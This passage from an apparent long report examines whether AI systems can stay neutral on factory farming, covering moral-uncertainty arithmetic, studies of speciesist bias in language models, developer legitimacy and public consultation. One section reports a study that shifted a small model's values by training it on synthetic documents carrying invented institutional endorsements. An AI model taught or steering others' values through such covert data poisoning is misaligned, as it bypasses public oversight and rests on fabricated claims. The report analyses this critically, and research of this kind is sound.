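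A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the second argument. If there are ten such questions and a society has a 95% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So it has a 40% chance of at least one serious error, even though confidence about each question separately would be justified. With 15 questions, the chance rises to 54%.

These arguments make it harder to defend a practice by pointing out that nearly everyone accepts it, but they don't identify which accepted practice is the catastrophe. Factory farming is an obvious candidate because of the number of animals and the open doubt about how they live, but an opponent of abortion can use the same reasoning against abortion. Williams recommends that societies put more effort into finding their moral mistakes and stay flexible enough to correct them quickly. That gives an AI a reason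 to keep raising the question of factory farming with people, but not to tell them the answer.

### A test for four practices

Factory farming, eating well-kept animals, eating dogs and bullfighting all have informed defenders, so the existence of disagreement can't show which are moral errors and which are matters of reasonable disagreement. The law can't either, since it varies by place and date. South Korea's parliament voted in 2024 to end the dog meat trade from 2027, and it would be odd if eating dogs became a moral error on the day the law took effect. A test of harm to third parties would rule out all four if death harms animals and none if animals don't count morally, so applying it assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

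A better test is to ask why people disagree. Careful people can differ because of what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, but people also differ because they are ignorant, stand to gain from one answer, or apply a principle only when it suits them. A disagreement is reasonable to the extent that it persists among people who know the facts, have little at stake and apply their reasons consistently. The disagreement over slavery fails this test because slavery's defenders held false beliefs about enslaved people, many profited from their labour, and none would have accepted the same treatment for themselves.

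| Practice | Do defenders know the facts? | Do their reasons carry over to other cases? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating well-kept animals | Mostly | Often, if they would accept a quick death for any well-kept animal | Reasonable disagreement |
| Factory farming | Often not | Rarely, since few would let anyone keep dogs this way | Mostly error, with reasonable disagreement about costs |
| Eating dogs | Mostly | Yes, if they judge dogs and pigs by how they lived | As reasonable as eating pigs kept the same way |
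| Bullfighting | Yes, the suffering is in full view | Rarely, since few would accept a dogfight as art | Closer to error than to reasonable disagreement |

The test gives no reason to rank dog meat below pork, though many people in Europe and America would expect dog meat to do worst. Bullfighting is a more awkward case. A fighting bull usually spends at least four years on open pasture before he dies in the ring, while a meat chicken spends about six weeks in a shed. A fan could reasonably say that he would rather be the bull. A person who buys factory-farmed chicken and calls bullfighting barbaric may therefore be reacting more to the public display than to the suffering, though this doesn't excuse what happens in the ring.

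Some people would still defend factory farming after passing all three parts of the test. A mother with little money may know how broiler chickens live, and may accept that her reasoning would also permit farming dogs this way if her children needed the food. People like her reasonably disagree with opponents of factory farming about how much a country may raise food prices for the sake of animals. People who pass the test and think the animals' treatment needs no justification are much harder to find.

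The test has weaknesses. Disinterested judges are rare, because nearly everyone eats meat and vegetarians have a stake too. A true view can also fail the test, because someone may hold it for bad reasons. But the test doesn't require an AI to decide first how much a pig matters. Researchers can also check much of the test by asking defenders of a practice what they know about that practice and what else their reasons would allow.

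### How language models have answered

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to ordinary remarks about using animals. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 1,003 first-person statements, including one praising a soft new pigskin jacket, and checked them by hand. They then asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong.

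On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They labelled statements about fur wrong most often (49%), followed by those about hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%), an order that roughly matches Western custom. More capable models were no more likely to label the statements wrong. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model labelled 30%, 19% and 21% of them wrong.

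The gap between 86% and 34% is less striking than it looks. A model can correctly use "speciesist" to mean treating species differently, without implying that doing so is wrong. The researchers also made the models choose between "wrong" and "acceptable", so a model following a neutrality norm had no neutral option. And the remark praising a pigskin jacket includes nothing about how the pig lived, so someone who objects to factory farming could call it acceptable.

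Another of their experiments gives better evidence of bias. They asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models continued the phrase neutrally or approvingly 59% of the time on average. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95% of the time. A neutral system would treat the two groups alike. The experiment was small, though, and Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to 71% of the prompts about farmed animals.

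The models appeared less speciesist than people on some tests and more so on others. Six of the seven that answered a standard questionnaire on speciesism scored well below the American average. When a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities both needed the same medicine, the models had no preference, whereas people chose the human. But when the choice was between one human and up to 100 dogs or pigs, the models nearly always saved the human, more consistently than adults do. They may have been weighing mental ability, or these well-known tests may have been in their training data. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has since withdrawn several of them from ChatGPT, so newer models may answer differently.

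### Singer's complaint and a reply

Peter Singer and a co-author criticised chatbots along similar lines in the magazine Nautilus. *“Moral Philosopher” Decries AI “Speciesism”*, a hostile reply on the Discovery Institute's site Science and Culture Today, quotes their main complaints. Singer and his co-author asked GPT-5.1 at least ten times for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues. Animal welfare appeared in six out of ten answers but never in the top three. They also found that chatbots readily give recipes for any animal except cats and dogs, and warned that a legal AI tool might assume that animals are property. They hoped that if AI systems considered the ethics of food, people might begin to buy fewer factory-farmed products.

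The reply is that the chatbots are right. Animals are property in law, most people cook cows and not cats, and an AI that left out these facts to promote animal rights would be untrustworthy. Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain the case for animal rights.

This is a good answer to questions of fact. A lawyer who asks who owns a herd of cattle needs to know what the law is, not what Singer thinks it should be. The different treatment of dog recipes also has some legal basis, because the United States has banned the slaughter of dogs and cats for food since 2018. But a chatbot that lists the most pressing ethical issues has to judge which matter most, and current law and custom don't determine where animal welfare should rank.

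A different problem for Singer and his co-author is that they want AI systems to change what people eat, which is the kind of mass influence a neutrality norm is meant to prevent. Their complaint is strongest where they ask only for consistency. A chatbot that raises ethical objections to eating a dog could also raise them about eating a factory-farmed pig, or raise them in neither case.

### Whether an AI can be neutral about meat

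In conversation, an AI can come fairly close to neutrality by giving the best arguments on each side, using production data rather than idyllic images of farms, and keeping its own view to itself. Word choice makes this harder. "Processing" a pig sounds milder than "killing" it, and "murdering" it assumes the vegan's conclusion. Jotautaitė and colleagues found euphemisms in 54% of the models' continuations about farmed animals and 22% of those about other animals.

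Avoiding the subject also favours one side. OpenAI tells its models that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Similarly, a chatbot's recipe for roast chicken that doesn't mention the farm presents buying the chicken as unremarkable, while one that adds a paragraph about broiler sheds presents it as suspect. The plain recipe is still the better default, because the user asked for a recipe, but it suits people who see no problem with buying the chicken better than people who do.

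Rawls accepted that no state can be neutral in its effects, since any set of laws helps some ways of life spread and causes others to fade. He thought a state could be neutral only in its aims, by not setting out to favour one religion or philosophy. An AI can meet this weaker standard if its developers don't train it to steer people towards or away from meat.

Aiming for neutrality doesn't help much when the AI has to act. An assistant that orders groceries has to choose which eggs to buy, and choosing the cheapest gives no weight to hens' welfare unless the shopper has said otherwise. OpenAI's treatment of a similar problem suggests a compromise. According to Clubic, if a user has told ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant, it should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, then order it if he confirms. If a shopper has said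 she objects to cages and later asks for the cheapest eggs, the assistant could likewise ask her once whether she wants to make an exception, which would remind her of her own view without supplying one.

The food plan leaves less room for compromise. The government will either grant permits for new pig sheds or refuse them, and omitting the subject leaves the present rules in place. An AI can still avoid choosing for the ministers by drafting several versions of the livestock chapter and stating the moral assumption behind each. It would have to include a version that keeps farming as it is, and present it as a choice like the others.

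### Acting under moral uncertainty

Someone who can't decide whether factory farming is wrong still has to buy food. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how people should act when they are unsure which moral view is correct. One answer, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts where possible, and weight how bad an action would be on each view by how likely that view is to be true.

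Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 90% chance that factory farming is acceptable and a 10% chance that it is gravely wrong. Avoiding factory-farmed products for a year would leave her 5 units worse off, counting money, pleasure and trouble. If factory farming is gravely wrong, buying those products for a year is as bad as losing 200 units.

| Choice | If acceptable (90%) | If gravely wrong (10%) | Expected value |
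|---|---|---|---|
| Buy factory-farmed products | 0 | −200 | −20 |
| Avoid them | −5 | −5 | −5 |

She should avoid them, although she thinks they are probably fine. In general, if *p* is her credence that the practice is wrong, *W* is how bad it would then be and *C* is the cost of avoiding it, she should avoid it when

*p* × *W* > *C*

With these numbers, the break-even credence is 5/200, or 2.5%, so she could justify continuing to buy only if she were more than 97.5% sure that factory farming isn't gravely wrong. Few people who have looked into the subject would claim to be that sure.

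The obvious objection to this method is that it lets tiny credences determine what we should do. A driver might give a 1 in 10,000 chance to the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. If her car kills 10,000 insects a year, her expected wrongdoing equals killing one person a year, so by this method she should stop driving. The method would forbid almost any activity if someone could describe a view on which it was wrong enough. Huemer's calculation about factory farming is open to the same objection.

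One way to stop unlikely, high-stakes views from dominating a decision is to ignore very small credences, though any cut-off is arbitrary. Another is to act on whichever view seems most likely, which would let the shopper buy her chicken but ignores the stakes. A doctor who thought a pill had a 10% chance of killing her patient wouldn't prescribe it for a mild headache because it was probably safe. A credence of 10% is also far too large to dismiss as remote, so the objection weakens the shopper's reasoning much less than the driver's.

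A deeper problem is how to justify the figure of 200. If a moral view adds up pleasure and pain, the badness of factory farming depends on how much the animals suffer. On a view that gives animals rights, violating them may be wrong in a way that can't be converted into amounts of money or pleasure. Nobody has found an agreed way to put such views on one scale. If the shopper set *W* at 40 instead of 200, her expected loss from buying would be only 4, and she could go on buying. Brian Weatherson, in *Running Risks Morally* (2014), objects to the whole approach. He thinks people should care about things such as the welfare of animals, rather than about avoiding wrongdoing as such, and that moral uncertainty therefore doesn't call for hedging the way factual uncertainty does.

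The argument is also weaker for a government than for a shopper. A shopper who gives up cheap chicken mainly affects herself. A ban would also affect families who can barely afford meat, and imposing that loss on them might be a serious wrong too. If the government sees a 10% chance that it would be as bad as factory farming would be if it is wrong, the ban has an expected moral harm of 20 on top of the ordinary loss of 5, for a total of 25. That exceeds the 20 expected from leaving the farms open. Compensating poor households would remove most of that risk, so the reasoning favours a ban with compensation over one without it.

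An AI could do these calculations for the food plan, but the result would depend on whose credences it used. If it used its own, it would be taking a side while appearing only to calculate. It could instead ask a sample of citizens how likely it is that factory farming is gravely wrong, and how much they would give up to avoid taking part in a wrong that serious. Many people who would tell a pollster that factory farming isn't wrong might still put the chance that it is gravely wrong well above 2.5%.

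## Who may decide the question for an AI

Unlike the government that ordered the food plan, the company that trained the AI doesn't answer to voters, yet its choices affect how the AI describes a pig shed and which options the AI leaves out. Even if the company were right about factory farming, citizens could ask what entitles it to apply its view to their country's farms.

Who may decide is a question of legitimacy, which is separate from whether the decision is correct. A decision is legitimate if whoever makes it has the right to make it for the people it binds. If a parliament votes after a fair debate to keep hens in cages, its decision may be legitimate but wrong. A general who seizes power and bans the cages has no right to make that decision, even if the ban greatly helps the hens.

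How much legitimacy a decision needs depends partly on how easily people can escape it. A reader who dislikes a vegan cookbook can buy a different one, but nobody can opt out of a national farming law. Chatbots fall in between, because users can switch to a competitor, but the competitor may behave much the same.

Legitimacy is only one of the things that matter. Americans who helped enslaved people escape in the 1850s broke laws that elected politicians had passed, and they were right to. Someone who thinks factory farming is a comparable wrong may care more about ending it than about who has the right to decide, but people with opposite convictions can be just as certain.

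### Why leaving the question alone is a choice

A language model can acquire views about animals even if its company tries to give it none, because it learns from text written mostly by people who eat meat, and then from raters who judge which answers are helpful and which are preachy. In the experiment described earlier, models readily continued phrases about killing pigs but refused when the animal was a dog. They probably picked up this difference without any company planning it.

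Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) concludes that no alignment is neutral, because every training method requires someone to decide what counts as harm. The charity argues that if a company trains its models to avoid racism but not to consider animals' suffering, it has assumed that people can ignore that suffering.

Some companies may never have thought about the question. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found no discussion of animals in 77 courses on AI or computer ethics. Animals appeared in seven of more than 200 papers and books, and in only one of 72 statements of AI ethics principles, the Serbian government's. The welfare of hypothetical conscious machines came up far more often. But a company that has been told how its model treats pigs and leaves the model unchanged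 has made a choice.

A view that a model absorbs from millions of writers has some connection to what people think, even if people who write a lot online count for more, whereas a view that a few employees select may have none. The company is responsible in both cases, but it owes the public a fuller explanation when it deliberately changes what the model learned.

### The developer and the customer

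Someone has to write the training instructions, and the developer knows best what training can achieve. Newspapers choose their editorial line without holding a vote, and a developer could claim the same freedom. A developer can also act before public opinion changes. As Animal Ethics notes, Anthropic's constitution for Claude mentions the welfare of animals and all sentient beings, which no election or law required.

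The main objection is that a few companies build the most widely used models, and the public can't vote their staff out. The staff may not hold typical views either. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* says its author can't think of a single long-standing AI safety researcher who would refuse to take the question of animal consciousness seriously. If the people who train models are similar, animals may benefit, but for reasons the public never approved. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a post by the animal charity Anima International, raises the opposite worry, that those who set the targets inside companies may not share advocates' goals. A change of management could move a company from one situation to the other.

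Another option is to let customers decide. This works well for many personal requests, because a vegan can ask for a cake without eggs and a hunter for a venison stew, and neither has to accept the other's diet. But the animals affected aren't customers, and some of the customers whose choices affect the most animals aren't choosing their own dinner. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, mention AI systems that monitor and manage conditions inside farms that confine animals. If the customer's wishes settle the matter, a system that a chicken producer uses to raise output will take the birds' welfare into account only when it affects their growth.

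The customer for the food plan is an elected government, and parliament can reject what the AI drafts. Ministers therefore have a better claim than the developer to decide how many pig sheds the country should have. But they can use that authority only if they know their options. If the developer has trained the AI to avoid recommending new sheds, or to treat animal welfare as a fringe concern, ministers may approve the plan without realising that the developer has already narrowed their options.

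### What happened when companies asked the public

Public consultation gives some of the people who will live with an AI a say in how it behaves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the widely supported proposals into a "public constitution" and trained a small model on it. About half of its ideas overlapped with the company's own constitution, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's constitution.

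Participants could write their own proposals, so any of them could have raised the treatment of animals. But a proposal needed broad support to be included, and a rule about factory farming might have divided participants too much to qualify. In that case, Anthropic would have trained the model without the rule, and whatever the model had already learned about farm animals would have remained.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different exercise, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

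That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. Public agreement with the Model Spec also doesn't mean that the public authorised OpenAI to write it.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges that such a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

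OpenAI describes strong agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreement on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. None of these topics is about animals. OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants had little opportunity to raise a subject it had left out, although they could explain their rankings in their own words.

The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI that the Université de Montréal began developing in 2017, includes animals. Its first principle is that AI must permit the well-being of "all sentient beings" to grow. According to Coghlan and colleagues, the declaration followed deliberations among citizens. The drafters, rather than the citizens, may have introduced the wording about sentient beings.

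Polls about farming don't show what people want from an AI. Someone who wants hens out of cages may not want a recipe app to mention them. A committed meat eater may still want an AI that runs a slaughterhouse to raise the alarm when the stunning equipment fails. A useful survey would therefore have separate questions about AI systems that suggest recipes, buy groceries, manage farms and advise governments. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is investing in further ways of collecting public feedback, which could include such questions.

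Even a perfect survey would consult only people, though, and most of them benefit from cheap meat.

### Who could speak for animals

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defends a broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). People often use this principle to argue that foreigners should have some influence over a country's pollution. Taken literally, the principle also seems to include hens, since the food plan will affect their lives more than any citizen's.

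But being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but they don't get a vote on whom she marries. A defender of the principle can answer that none of the suitors has a right to marry her, and limit the principle to interests that others have a duty to respect. Whether hens should have a say then depends on whether people owe them decent treatment. Most people believe they do, but the principle can't be used to prove it to someone who disagrees.

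Animals also can't vote or explain what they want. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose treating domesticated animals as fellow citizens. They point out that people with severe cognitive disabilities can often express wishes with the help of carers who know them well, and they think people can interpret animals' behaviour similarly. Alasdair Cochrane argues in *Sentientist Politics* (2018) for dedicated representatives to speak for animals in parliaments. For AI, such a representative could sit on the panel that revises a company's rules, or comment on the food plan before parliament votes.

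Some weaker protections already exist. The Center for Reducing Suffering points to Article 13 of an EU treaty as a legal foundation for protecting animals in AI governance. The article requires governments to pay full regard to animals' welfare when they make policy on matters such as farming and transport, while respecting religious rites and cultural traditions. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, includes risks to "non-human welfare" among its examples of risks that companies should identify. Coghlan and colleagues report that the drafters included this example after people asked them to cover risks to animals.

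The obvious objection is that hens can't dismiss a representative who serves them badly. People would have to appoint her. A meat-eating majority might choose someone from the poultry industry, and if animal charities made the choice, they would gain extra influence for their own views. Charities also disagree among themselves. Anima International lists disputes over whether some farmed animals have lives worth living, how much a pig matters compared with a shrimp, and how far people should intervene in nature. The post's author gives a 10% chance that hens in battery cages have lives that are good on balance.

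These problems are serious if the representative can vote or veto, but much less serious if she can only present evidence and demand reasons. For example, she could require the AI to report how each version of the food plan would affect sows, and parliament would still decide.

### Why every minority might want control

Some animal advocates want to influence AI systems' values before others settle them. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* retells a story in which advocates in the 1930s decide that factory farming will never take off, and realise their mistake only once the industry is entrenched. The charity has set up a team to steer AI towards concern for animals.

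Anyone who thinks others are ignoring a grave wrong has the same reason as vegans to want AI to follow their own view. An opponent of abortion may want AI systems to protect fetuses, and a religious believer may want them to save souls. If each group insists on its own cause, they will never agree on a target, and whoever has the most power, which is unlikely to be vegans, will choose it.

A simple model shows when a group should accept a shared procedure instead, such as a vote or a citizens' assembly. Suppose a group values getting its own way at 1 and another group's victory at 0. Let *p* be its chance of winning a struggle for control, and let *s* be what it expects from the procedure. It does better under the procedure when

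*s* > *p*

With ten equally strong groups, each group's chance of winning a struggle, *p*, is 0.1, so a procedure is better for a group than a struggle even if its value to that group, *s*, is only 0.2. But animal advocates who believe AI researchers sympathise with them may think their *p* is much higher. And if the procedure counts only the wishes of people who like cheap meat, *s* may be close to zero for the advocates, which would give them good reason to bypass it. Giving animals a representative would raise the advocates' *s*, so people who care little about hens might still accept one to make a struggle for control less likely.

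Capturing an AI company's alignment target means fixing it in a way that others can't see or undo. A charity that publishes an argument or petitions the company is trying to influence it, but leaves others free to answer. One suggestion from Anima International comes close to capture. The author thinks it may be enough to teach AI systems compassion for every being that can suffer. Animal advocates could promote this principle together with people concerned about digital minds, "without emphasizing animal welfare", because that emphasis might provoke opposition. The principle would be public, but people might accept it without realising what its supporters expect it to mean for farms.

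### How a small group changed a model's answers

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested how easily a small group could make a model more compassionate towards animals. They work for the organisation Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and were open about their aim. *How midtraining can help robustly align LLMs to animals*, a post about the work, criticises the usual "helpful, harmless, honest" training for ignoring non-humans and adds, "We set out to change that."

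The researchers had an AI model write about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports and policy papers. The documents described organisations that got better results by considering animals' welfare, and claimed that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for other beings, but never told the reader to care about animals. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on these documents, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers from an AI.

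Both copies then answered 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and urban planning. Another AI model graded the answers on criteria such as whether they considered the animals' interests and suggested less harmful alternatives. The researchers repeated the test after giving both copies ordinary training unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary training afterwards | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
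|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large effect at first, but after 5,000 ordinary examples the two copies were practically indistinguishable. Both scores rose between the second and third tests, although the extra examples weren't about animals. This suggests the test partly measures how well a model answers questions in general. The comparison also favours the documents, because they contained about 27 times as much text about compassion as the answers the other copy learned from.

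The grading may have favoured them too. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both to write the documents and to grade the answers. In a separate experiment, they had different models write the documents. Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, Claude's to 38.4% and Grok's to 37.3%. Gemini may have written better documents, or it may have given higher grades to answers that resembled its own writing. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet checked its grades against those of human experts.

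The study shows that a small group can temporarily change a small model it controls, but not that outsiders could change a commercial chatbot, which goes through far more training afterwards. A developer could do so much more easily, since it could keep compassionate documents in the training data throughout and check whether the effect was fading.

The program that produced the documents named randomly chosen institutions as having confirmed the claims, and the researchers found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective. Even someone who wants AI systems to care about pigs might object to teaching them with invented endorsements. Brazilek and Tidmarsh published their data and warn that others could use the same technique to instil bad values. They want developers to disclose such training and involve a range of groups in choosing which values to teach.

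### A basic level of concern for animals

Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals*, propose a compromise that asks relatively little of people who eat meat. Singer is one of the authors, as is Moret, whose earlier proposal would have given every sentient being a place in the extrapolation base. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should prevent harm to animals when doing so doesn't involve significant costs.
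2. AI systems trained with little regard for animals are likely to harm them, both soon and in the long term.
3. Developers can give these systems a basic concern for animals that would greatly reduce the harm.
4. So there are strong moral reasons to give AI systems at least this basic concern.

One can accept the opening premise without thinking that animals matter as much as people or that eating them is wrong. The argument also requires that a model can be given basic concern for animals without losing much else. Brazilek and Tidmarsh provide a little evidence that it can, because training on their documents caused no significant loss on tests of general ability or safety. In one comparison, a model trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents about urban density.

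The paper recommends policies for both AI companies and governments. Animal Ethics, a charity that cites the paper in support of a similar standard, gives examples of what basic concern would involve. A self-driving car would take a slightly different route to avoid hitting animals if the drawbacks were minimal. An AI that designs production methods would reject a method that increased suffering if a cheap alternative existed. The charity also wants independent audits of how AI systems affect animals, public disclosure of the principles companies use in training, and provisions about animals in AI law.

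How much the standard would change farming depends on what counts as a "significant" cost. If better ventilation in chicken sheds added a tenth of a percent to the price of meat, the AI clearly should recommend it. Closing all factory farms would be expensive, so basic concern alone wouldn't require it. A cage ban that adds $2 to the price of a dozen eggs is harder to classify. Californians voted for a ban despite the extra cost, but few Europeans told pollsters they would pay much more for better animal welfare.

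The standard would become more demanding if protecting animals became cheaper. If a company learned to make chicken meat without raising chickens, at the same price and quality, ending factory farming would no longer cost shoppers much, although farmers would still need help. People who accept the standard today may not realise how demanding it could eventually become.

A majority could probably accept the principle, because most people already say that farm animals deserve protection and condemn needless cruelty. They may be more suspicious of where it leads. Coghlan and Parker commented on the paper's emphasis on "basic" concern. The reply, *Navigating AI-Animal Alignment* (2026), says that the emphasis reflected practical constraints, not a limit of principle, and that developers should go further as this becomes feasible and desirable. A farmer might therefore see the compromise as a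 first step towards closing his farm. But modest laws often have supporters who want stronger ones, and few people think this makes the laws illegitimate. The farmer would have a stronger complaint if developers could raise the standard later without asking anyone.

Customers might also object to paying for a value that someone else selected. Anima International suggests that an AI that buys food for a company should choose meat and eggs from better-kept animals, even at a reasonably higher price. The developer could make this the default, tell customers what it costs and let them switch it off. This would respect their right to decide how to spend their money, but would protect fewer animals than a mandatory rule would.

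In the food plan, the AI could list every measure that would reduce suffering, from better ventilation to a ban on cages, with what each would cost and who would pay. It could recommend the very cheap ones and leave parliament to decide which of the others cost too much. An animal representative could check the list for omissions, and farmers could challenge the cost estimates.
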